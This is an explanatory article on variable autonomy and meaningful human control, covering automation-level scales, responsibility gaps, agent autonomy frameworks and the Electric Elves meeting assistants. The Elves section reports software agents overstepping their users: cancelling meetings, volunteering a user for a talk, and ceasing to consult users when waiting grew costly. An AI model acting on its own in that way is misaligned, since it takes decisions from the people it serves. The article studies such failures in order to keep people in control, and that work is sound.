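# Variable autonomy and meaningful human control

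## Variable autonomy and meaningful human control: the basic terms

Many cars can now steer, brake and keep their distance on a motorway while the driver watches. The driver presses a button to start the system, lets it run for forty miles, and takes the wheel back before the exit. During that trip the car has worked at two levels of autonomy. A level of autonomy is the way human and machine divide the work and decisions at a given moment, and variable autonomy is the ability to change that division while the system is running. Robots, aircraft and software assistants can also have variable autonomy.

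Roboticists have wanted variable autonomy since the 1970s, mostly for practical reasons. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, a review of 42 papers, give the example of a disaster robot with an unreliable network connection. While the connection holds, a remote operator can drive the robot; when it drops, the robot may have to carry on by itself. Their definition requires that the level of autonomy "varies during operation in response to changes in context". Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, define it more narrowly as a system in which a human and a robot can trade control by switching between levels. Under both definitions, a machine with several settings does not qualify if the operator has to pick one at the start and keep it.

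### Five questions about a changing level

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, describe such systems by asking which aspect of autonomy changes, who changes it, how, why and when. All five questions can be answered for the motorway car because it is a simple case.

Autonomy has several parts, and a designer can vary one without changing the others. Methnani and colleagues separate permissions (what the system may do on its own), obligations (how many tasks fall to it) and capabilities (for instance, what information it can access). In the car, the software takes over steering and speed, while the driver still chooses the destination. The driver switches control by pressing the button or taking the wheel, though some cars can also switch it themselves.

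Autonomy can change in steps or along a sliding scale. The car's autonomy changes in steps, since the steering function is either on or off. Reinmund and colleagues describe a drone interface that lets the operator limit where and for how long the aircraft may fly on its own, and gradually tighten or loosen those limits.

A change can also be preventive, as when a driver takes the wheel because she sees roadworks ahead, or corrective, as when she grabs it because the car is drifting over the line. A driver making a corrective change usually has much less time.

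The remaining question is when the level of autonomy changes. Designers settle some changes in advance, as when a manufacturer allows the steering function only on motorways, and leave others to be decided during operation. According to Reinmund and colleagues, changes settled in advance make the machine predictable but rigid, while changes made during operation let it cope with surprises but make its behaviour harder to foresee. The timescale also varies widely. One of their examples is a care robot that starts by reminding an older person to take medicine and takes on more as that person's condition gets worse, which could take months or years.

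### Who may change the level

Who changes the level of autonomy is the most important of the five questions for control. In a human-initiative system, only the human may change the level. In a machine-initiative system, only the system may (some authors write "system initiative" or "AI-initiative"). In a mixed-initiative system, either may.

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes an experimental robot with two levels of autonomy. At the first level, the operator drives the robot with a joystick. At the second, the operator clicks on a spot on a map, and the robot plans a route and drives there. Under human-initiative control, only the operator decides when to switch levels. Under mixed-initiative control, software can switch them too, and the researchers trained that software on the switches human operators had made in earlier trials. The robot and its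 two levels are the same under both kinds of control.

Some cases are easy to misclassify. Reinmund and colleagues describe a design in which the robot estimates its chance of reaching the goal and, on that basis, asks the operator to change the level of autonomy. This is still human-initiative, because the robot can only ask and the operator can refuse. Machine-initiative systems can also depend on a human. A robot that returns itself to manual control needs somebody at the controls who is paying attention, and that person may have had nothing to do for the past hour. The motorway car is human-initiative if only the driver can start and stop the steering function. If the function also switches itself off when the lane markings disappear, the car is mixed-initiative, and a driver who doesn't know this may not be ready to take over.

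Reinmund and colleagues take a separate distinction, between traded and shared control, from a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank. In traded control, human and machine take turns having full control, as when a driver hands over the steering and later takes it back. In shared control, they act on the same task at the same time, as when a driver keeps steering while a motor adds small corrections through the same wheel.

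Authors disagree about whether shared control counts as variable autonomy. Chiou and colleagues treat it as a single level, in which the software blends its commands with the operator's and nobody switches anything. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of the field's two main branches, the other being systems whose level changes. The first usage is more convenient for asking who may change the level, because a motor that nudges the steering wheel doesn't change who has that authority.

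The umbrella term itself is even less settled. "Adjustable autonomy" is the most common name in the papers that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, but its meaning varies. Contreras and colleagues reserve it for systems in which only humans change the level of autonomy. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) uses it for software agents that vary their own autonomy, handing a decision to a person when they calculate that doing so is worth the interruption. Other authors use it interchangeably with "sliding autonomy" or "mixed-initiative control". Readers therefore have to check in each paper who or what changes the level of autonomy.

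Another set of terms describes the person's role while the system runs. A human in the loop takes part in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. A human out of the loop has no part in the system's decisions while it runs, often because no person could react fast enough. Methnani and colleagues object to choosing one of these roles permanently, since the need for human involvement changes with the situation. Variable autonomy lets the person move between them. The driver of the motorway car is in the loop while driving through town and on the loop once the steering function is running.

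### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Most engineers who worked on variable autonomy wanted people and robots to perform better together. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after launch. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, identify that paper as the first to use the phrase. By May 2014, meaningful human control was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

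UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, pointed out in 2014 that Article 36 had explicitly called for control over *individual attacks*, but that as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, users often didn't specify what should be controlled. It could be the attack, the whole weapon system, or only the weapon's critical functions. Horowitz and Scharre worried that the phrase would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and proposed three components. First, the people using the weapon make informed, conscious decisions. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over it.

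On this view, distance and speed do not in themselves rule out meaningful human control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide, yet Horowitz and Scharre count the pilot as having meaningful control. They do not say the same of a person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, although that person is also "in the loop". Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and no place in existing international humanitarian law.

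The idea arose chiefly from a worry about blame. Suppose an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war when it works properly, but malfunctions and hits the wrong target. People designed, tested and launched it, but none of them chose that target. Horowitz and Scharre call the result an accountability gap. Philosophers more often call it a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine causes harm and nobody had the kind of control over it that would make it fair to hold them responsible.

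One remedy is to make someone named in advance, perhaps the commanding officer, liable whatever happens. This may be enough for compensation, because some kinds of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. Criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that convicting someone who lacked these would be morally unfair, and that courts might well find it hard to do.

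### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own answer on a theory of responsibility for ordinary human action. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble in the street and know that he ought to help, but be unable to leave the house. His decision-making fails to respond to a reason he accepts. Someone who acts after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, adapt the two requirements to it, and regard both resulting conditions as necessary for meaningful human control.

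The first is tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To say what "respond" means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which looks at what would happen if things were different. Take a commander who would call off an attack if there were children at the target. The system has to meet two requirements about the facts:

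- if children were present, it would register that they were;
- if no children were present, it would not register any.

The system must also respond to the commander's reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A system can fail this condition even if all its results are correct. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf photographs it was trained on had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

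Whether a machine meets the tracking condition can depend on what the people around it know, so even a faulty instrument can meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, because they can correct for it, but not for a new crew who haven't been told.

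The reasons may belong to designers, lawmakers or others involved, rather than to the person at the controls, so a self-driving car can track the rules of the road and ignore its owner's private view of speed limits. The reasons also do not have to be good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control over it in this sense, which is part of what makes the commander guilty.

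The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements.

Tracing can base responsibility for an outcome on an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check before the flight that the system will allow him to do his duty. If he could have checked but didn't, and later cannot stop an automatic manoeuvre, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. If he checked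 properly but relied on an engineer who did the work badly, responsibility might trace back to the engineer.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which control fails without anyone having bad intentions. The programmers of a weapon know its limits exactly, but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility, but have had too little training and think the weapon is better than it is. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, which creates a responsibility gap. A clearer liability rule would not close the gap, because the commanders still would not understand the weapon. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count training as part of control. They make the same point about cars with assisted cruise control, where designers need evidence that drivers are able and motivated to do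 their part when needed.

Methnani and colleagues propose variable autonomy as a way of meeting both conditions, but the power to change the level of autonomy is useful only if a person has the chance to use it. A driver can be entitled to take back control, notice the danger half a second too late, and still face charges afterwards. Any such system therefore raises three separate questions: who may change the level, whether that person can do so in time and with enough understanding of what the machine is doing, and who answers for the result.

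## The ten-level scale of automation and its critics

Engineers often describe a level of autonomy with a number, a practice that began with underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied vehicles with mechanical arms that a person controlled from the surface, and set out ten ways of dividing the work between that person and a computer. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do a diver's job alone, but engineers could give a computer parts of the job. At MIT, where Sheridan worked, designers planned for one experimental arm to unscrew a nut at the press of a button, once the operator had taught it the movements. The operator could take back control at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop.

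The original table of levels was three pages long. Most later authors use a condensed version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The human makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
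7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if the human asks.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most when the operator isn't paying attention. At level 5 the machine waits for her approval, while at level 6 it acts once her time to veto runs out. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she is told afterwards. The scale doesn't specify who may move the system from one level to another, so a robot at level 6 could be human-initiative, machine-initiative or mixed-initiative.

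Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale in 2000. They separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and gave each its own level of automation, from low to high. A ship's defence system might find and track incoming objects by itself, leave the decision to fire to an officer, and then aim and fire automatically. It would rate low on deciding and high on the other three functions. The three researchers advised designers to choose each level by looking first at its effects on the human, such as workload, situational awareness and loss of skill, and then at how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be.

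### From undersea arms to cars and AI agents

The best-known later scale, for cars, comes from SAE International, an engineering body that sets standards for the vehicle industry. It runs from level 0, no driving automation, to level 5. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road, like the motorway car. At level 3 it does all the driving under limited conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted, and some traffic laws change the driver's duties at this level. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over within its set conditions, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could.

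In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) trace scales for AI agents back through the SAE levels to the undersea scale. AI agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. The paper adopts the agent scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

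Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with a single agent and a single request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- **Operator:** the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
- **Collaborator:** user and agent divide the plan between them and work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
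- **Consultant:** the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take control directly.
- **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only for specified risky steps.
- **Observer:** the user watches, and can do little more than shut the agent down in an emergency.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's decision, so the model and its tools can stay the same at every level. But their definition allows a "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent that checks every step with a second agent could get a low autonomy score even though no person is involved.

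### What a single number hides

Two rescue drones can both have "medium" autonomy but automate different tasks. One searches its own camera pictures for survivors while a pilot flies it. The other flies itself while the pilot searches the pictures. If the software fails, the first may miss a survivor and the second may hit a wall, so the pilots have to watch for different things. Parasuraman and Christopher Miller later argued that a single score for a whole system is an average over its subtasks.

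Rating the four functions separately helps, but a system can still be at several levels at once. A military drone can follow a route by itself while one person points its camera and another decides whether to attack. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, says in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that some functions in a mission may need a human in the loop while the computer runs others, and that the division can change from one phase to the next.

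The word "autonomy" also covers several things that can change separately. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues wrote in response to the Board's report, rejects the idea that autonomy has a single dimension. It separates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. In earlier work, Bradshaw and other colleagues had distinguished what a machine can, may and must do. These categories closely resemble the capabilities, permissions and obligations that Methnani and colleagues use.

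A hospital delivery robot's capabilities, permissions and duties can change separately. Suppose the robot can use the lift, but the hospital forbids it. If the night staff remove the ban, the robot has more permission and the same capability. If the hospital then sends the porters home, the robot has to deliver every blood sample, with no new capabilities or permissions. Either change could count as "raising the level", but the hospital needs to check whether the robot is safe around people in a lift after the first, and to plan for breakdowns after the second.

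Matthew Johnson, another author of the myths article, objects to the idea of dividing up the work. His alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, the ways in which human and machine rely on each other during a task. For example, a remote operator may be working with a robot that has to open a door. A designer using a levels chart might simply assign the handle to the robot. A coactive designer would also ask how the operator could help, perhaps by marking the handle on the video when the robot's sensors cannot find it. The operator would then need to see what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper on driving, draws a similar contrast between asking "who does what" and asking "how to work together". If a robot's designers consider only who does what, its operator may be able to take over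 the whole job but not help with part of it.

The most serious omission for human control may be whether anyone can stop the machine. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* examines a US Defense Department directive that classes weapons as autonomous even if an operator can override them. A naval gun that its crew can stop during an engagement therefore gets the same label as one that they cannot stop.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

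Drawing on objections of this kind, a Defense Science Board task force told the Defense Department to abandon levels of autonomy and use a different framework for designing and evaluating systems. The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

The Defense Science Board gave two main reasons. First, levels direct attention to the computer rather than to how well the computer and its operator work together. Second, they suggest that a vehicle can operate at one fixed level for a whole mission. The Board thought that developers had misread Sheridan by treating his vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment as a roadmap, with each level a harder engineering goal than the last. Designers who followed the roadmap added functions to the machine but neglected the displays and tools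 that operators needed, so the military had to fill the gaps with extra staff.

The Board proposes a replacement with three parts. Designers should consider what each person in the chain of command needs, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. They should plan how the division of work will change between the start, middle and end of a mission. They should also spell out the trade-offs, such as the one between performing very well in expected conditions and coping with surprises. The Board's example of a bad trade-off is drone patrols. Planners had expected about 20 patrol orbits, but demand rose to 85 around the clock. A single combat air patrol could need 170 people to support it.

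The Board rejected a set of fixed steps as a basis for design, but it still wanted the military to use more autonomy. It described autonomy as a continuum that starts at complete human control. In its second recommendation, to plan for a changing division of work, it came close to recommending variable autonomy.

### Why the scales survive

Sheridan has defended the levels by saying he never meant them as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). On this view, the scale is a tool for comparing and describing systems, and critics are blaming it for how other people have used it.

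Researchers have used levels to make comparisons. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber had people perform a simulated control task with different divisions of work, and made the automation fail several times. In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen actions. When the automation failed, however, people recovered less well if they had been taken out of that part of the task. The experimenters could not have shown this contrast without some way to order the conditions.

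Results from simplified tasks may not carry over to a real control room. Kaber himself later suggested that models of levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, critics of such models, agreed and called the gap between prediction and observation frustrating.

Defenders can also argue that lawyers, managers and customers need a simple scale. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a scale for reviewing AI agents at ExxonMobil, where the reviewers include legal and risk staff as well as engineers. They chose five levels, arguing that people will apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. Each level has an informal name for the human's part: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

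A simple scale can still mislead. Canellas and Haga argue that the levels for cars have serious flaws in both design and communication, and Sheridan likewise considered the US road safety regulator's categories unsuited to their purpose. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) ask whether it is sensible for a level 3 system to switch itself off when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. A buyer who knows only that a car is "level 3" does not know what it will do in that situation. Levels are therefore easier to defend in research, where the experimenter knows exactly what each number stands for, than in selling cars.

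### Splitting the scale

Recent work on AI agents tends to keep numbered levels but use more than one scale. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In practice, agency depends on an agent's tools. A program that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has lower autonomy and higher agency.

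Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe agency on a second five-level scale. At level 1, an agent can only reason about material that somebody gives it. At level 2 it can also use safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources, such as a database of court cases. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as adding a draft note to a file. At level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission. Safin and Balta argue that the two scales constrain each other. When people check less of an agent's work, they catch fewer of its mistakes, so the agent's tools should allow less damage. They also point out that approving an action does not make it reversible, so a mistaken payment is just as hard to recover if a manager signed it off.

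Zheng and colleagues draw a different distinction, between what an agent can do and what its organisation permits. They compare an agent to an employee who is able to do a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit, and then look for a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the organisation should not deploy the agent in that form. The organisation can later raise or lower the permission without rating the capability again. However, the permission scale also includes reversibility. At the third level, people must approve the agent's actions or be able to undo or mitigate them, while at the fourth the actions may be irreversible. Safin and Balta's two scales keep permission and reversibility separate, which makes it easier to see which one has changed.

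Other schemes add more dimensions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat autonomy as one of five, separate from how an agent interacts with its environment. Liu and colleagues score twelve, including reversibility and the number of systems an agent can reach. But they put every agent at Feng's level 5 in the highest risk tier, whatever its other scores, so that averaging cannot hide one severe risk. As a result, an agent that only scans new legislation and posts summaries goes in the same tier as one that makes payments unsupervised, although Safin and Balta consider the first arrangement workable even under strict rules.

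### One number, two arrangements

Suppose a city's purchasing office runs an agent at level 5 on Feng's scale, with a supervisor as observer. In spring the agent has read-only access. It compares contracts with public registers overnight and gives the supervisor a list of possible problems. If it has misread a contract, she crosses out the entry the next morning and no harm follows.

In autumn the office's IT administrator gives the agent access to the filing and payment systems, and it starts filing contracts and paying suppliers overnight. The supervisor is still the observer, she has the same stop button, and the agent is still at level 5. She also has the same authority to intervene, but by the time she finds a mistake in the morning, the payment has left the account or the filing can be reversed only through a formal cancellation.

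The administrator reduced the supervisor's control more than most changes of level would have, without changing the level. Responsibility has also become less clear. The supervisor accepts responsibility for the agent's work but may not know what it can now do, while the administrator knows but doesn't consider the results his job. If she doesn't know, the arrangement fails the tracing condition. Anyone who sets the level therefore needs to know which tools the agent has and be told when they change.

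The office could restore her control by keeping the agent at level 5 but letting it save only drafts, which a person then submits. Or it could lower the agent to level 4 and make the supervisor an approver, but level 4 is ambiguous too. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent stops when it judges that it should not continue alone. The supervisor would see every payment if there were a checkpoint before each one, but under escalation she would see only the payments the agent flags, and a wrong payment that it doesn't flag would go through without her review.

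## Electric Elves: software assistants that decide when to ask

An agent that escalates decisions to a person needs a rule for when to ask and a plan in case the person doesn't answer. A research group at the University of Southern California learned this around 2000 from its Electric Elves project, in which members began leaving part of their office routine to software assistants. Each member had an assistant named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It could postpone a meeting if its user was running late, put the user forward as a speaker, order lunch, and post the user's whereabouts on a web page. It contacted its user through a dialog box on the office computer, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld organiser.

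The most frequent and hardest decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew this better than Friday, which had only rough information about where the user was. But asking interrupted the user, who might not see the question for an hour while colleagues waited in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues, who worked on the system and used it themselves, point out that most earlier research had involved one person and one machine, so a slow answer kept nobody else waiting. Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut, for example, could act, do nothing or open a dialogue with its user, and was designed on the assumption that the user would answer promptly.

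### What went wrong in the first version

The first version of Friday learned from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees (branching series of questions), one to choose an action and the other to determine whether Friday should ask first.

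Early tests went well. But once Friday had asked, it waited for as long as the user took to answer. Colleagues turned up for meetings, heard nothing, and wasted their time. The researchers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday would act by itself. This helped, but when the group ran the system around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting between Milind Tambe, one of the researchers, and the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
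- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

Without a time limit, the transfer to the user was final, so an absent user could block the decision for everyone. The five-minute limit prevented this, but only by making a final transfer back to Friday, whether or not Friday was competent to decide. The limit also had little to do with how long users took to answer, which averaged five minutes for a dialog box, about an hour for a message to a Palm, and about two days for a question about giving a presentation. If answers arrive at a steady rate, a five-minute limit cuts off about 37 per cent of the answers from people at their desks and 92 per cent of those from people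 with a Palm.

The 50 postponements had another cause. Friday correctly applied a rule it had learned, but it evaluated each delay separately. One five-minute delay is a small nuisance, and the rule did not count the previous delays or compare them with a single longer one.

### Planning who holds the decision, and for how long

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single transfer with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that specifies who holds the decision and for how long. H means that the human holds the decision, A means that the agent makes it, and a number in brackets gives a time limit in minutes. The failed five-minute version is H(5)A. D stands for an action that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. In the strategy HDHA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, waits a while longer, and finally decides. The sequence ends as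 soon as the user or the agent makes the decision.

To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected value of each. For a strategy in which it asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, the calculation uses these quantities:

- p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, or roughly how likely the user is to answer at that moment.
- Qₕ(t) and Qₐ(t) are the expected quality of the human's decision and of the agent's. Quality includes both the chance of a mistake and the damage it would do.
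- W(t) is the total cost of having left the decision open until time t.
- S(T) is the probability that the user still hasn't answered at time T.

The expected value, EU, is then:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Qₐ(T) − W(T)]

The integral covers every moment before the time limit T when the user might answer. For each moment, it subtracts the penalty for waiting until then from the quality of the user's decision, and weights the result by the likelihood of an answer at that moment. The last term covers the case in which no answer comes and the agent decides at T.

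An action that delays a deadline causes a fixed amount of disruption but makes further waiting less harmful. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, waiting a little longer does only as much harm as it would have done 15 minutes before the original start time, but everybody has to rearrange their day.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose a user's answer is worth 4 points more than the agent's own choice, and answers arrive at a rate of 0.1 per minute, so the average wait is ten minutes. Each further minute of waiting subtracts 0.04 points times the number of minutes already waited, because colleagues get more annoyed as time passes.

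At any moment the agent can compare the benefit of waiting a little longer with the cost. The benefit is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points per minute, the chance of an answer times what the answer would add. After T minutes the cost is 0.04 × T points per minute. Early on, the benefit is larger. The two are equal when

0.1 × 4 = 0.04 × T

which gives T = 10. The agent should wait ten minutes and then decide for itself. Setting the derivative of the expected value to zero gives the same rule.

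The gain from asking depends on the limit:

| Time limit | Average gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.2 points |
| 10 minutes | 1.5 points |
| 20 minutes | 1.1 points |
| No limit | 0 points |

If the agent can wait without limit, the harm from long waits cancels the whole benefit of the user's better judgement. A limit that is wrong by a few minutes does much less harm. But the best limit depends heavily on how much better the user's answer would be than the agent's choice. If the user's answer were worth 40 points more, the agent should wait up to 100 minutes, and a limit of five minutes would lose more than half of the possible gain. Scerri and colleagues give the same explanation for the failures of H(5)A, which does well when Friday's judgement is about as good as the user's and very badly when Friday's is much worse.

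In the same example, suppose the agent has waited ten minutes without an answer and can reset the clock by postponing the meeting. The agent would then be back where it started, when asking was worth 1.5 points more than deciding at once. It should therefore postpone if the disruption would subtract less than about 1.5 points.

If waiting instead carries a constant penalty per minute, the agent should either act at once or wait indefinitely, rather than wait for a while and then take the decision back. The benefit of waiting is still 0.4 points per minute. If the penalty is 0.3 points, every minute of waiting is a net gain, so the agent should keep waiting. If the penalty is 0.5 points, every minute is a net loss, so the agent should act at once. At exactly 0.4 points, it makes no difference when the agent acts.

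Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version. If each further minute of waiting does no more harm than the last and the chance of an answer stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the user, even if the total harm could become high. In practice, the chance of an answer often falls as the silence continues, because the user may have left the phone in a drawer. The agent may then have good reason to stop waiting even if each minute does the same harm.

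They find that postponing helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer. The extra 15 minutes won't produce an answer if the user is very unlikely to give one, and they aren't needed if the user is about to answer. No single number of postponements is always best.

### From the formula to a working assistant

The researchers implemented this with Markov decision processes, which list the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the probability of each possible next situation, and a numerical reward. A standard algorithm works out the best action for every situation, taking into account what might happen afterwards. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations, which combined factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied.

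Friday lost points for keeping colleagues waiting, for moving a meeting and for contacting its user, and it lost more for a phone message than for a dialog box. It gained points if the meeting took place, and more if the user attended. The designers set an infinite penalty for a fourth postponement, which made another run of 50 postponements impossible. One of the resulting plans was to ask the user, wait if there was no reply, and later postpone the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

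The value of asking first depended on the user's situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model scored acting alone at 14.8 points, asking and then acting at 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely at −277. When the user was away from the department and only had to listen at a large meeting, asking first scored no higher than acting alone.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings postponed or cancelled. The Fridays usually made at least half of these changes on their own, and the users made the rest. The software also ran auctions to choose speakers for the research meeting. It picked the speaker in five of seven cases, and a person stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

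After the change to Markov decision processes, the Fridays never repeated the serious mistakes. They still made small ones, typically asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Because the new version ran for months in a real office, this is good evidence that it avoided disasters. The evidence that its decisions were close to the best possible is weaker, because the users belonged to the research group developing the system and nobody ran a simpler method alongside it for comparison.

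One simpler method did work for the auctions. The harm from waiting hardly varied between auctions, so a single strategy, asking and then acting, suited them all. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code and checked them against the logs of three auctions. The short program would have closed each auction within a few hours of when the original did.

They also tested whether longer strategies were useful outside their own office. In 70 per cent of computer-generated cases with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once. It was usually best to hand the decision to the most competent party and leave it there when the harm from waiting grew very slowly, but to give that party only a brief chance and then act when it grew fast.

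In another experiment, the researchers found a pattern they had not seen reported before. They raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting and counted the situations in which Friday would consult its user. The number rose at first and then fell. Friday could decide alone when the penalty was low because mistakes did little harm. But once the penalty was high enough, waiting for a reply became too harmful, so Friday decided alone even though its judgement was poor. It also stopped asking if the user was likely to take too long to answer. This is a serious limitation if such an agent is supposed to keep people in control, because it may leave the user out of decisions that are both urgent and difficult.

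### Adding the person's readiness

In the Elves model, a user either answers or doesn't, and an answer settles the matter. The designers assumed that any answer would be correct. This is reasonable for a question such as "will you be there at three?", but someone who takes over a moving vehicle must first work out what is happening. Later planning models include this preparation.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (2010), Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues include the operator's level of attention in the description of the situation. Attention can rise by only one level at a time, and the operator can take control only at the highest level. The operator can hand control back to the robot instantly. A robot approaching difficult ground therefore has to request attention several steps in advance, and its plan must allow for the operator ignoring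 the request. The researchers tried this with a small robot that drove itself through open areas and asked for help in cluttered ones.

*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) treats the operator's attention as a separate process that moves between states with certain probabilities. The operator can take over only in some states, for instance when she is aware of what the system is doing and not busy with something else. The paper assumes that a model of the operator already exists, though it suggests that statistical learning could supply one.

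A plan can also fail because the person never becomes ready. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can work alone under some conditions but may need human help to finish its task. He calls such a system strong if its planning takes human help into account and it always stays in a safe state, even when the help comes late. Otherwise it is weak. The Mars rover Curiosity shows what a safe state can look like: when it detects certain irregularities, it stops and waits for engineers on Earth. (It doesn't count as strong, because its own planning leaves the engineers out.)

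Whether a system is strong depends on what its designers assume about people. Zilberstein's definition assumes that the person will eventually respond, and he lists reasons why human behaviour is hard to predict. People learn, sometimes very quickly, and even competent people make mistakes. They also need time to switch from another activity, and how much time depends on the activity and how tired they are.

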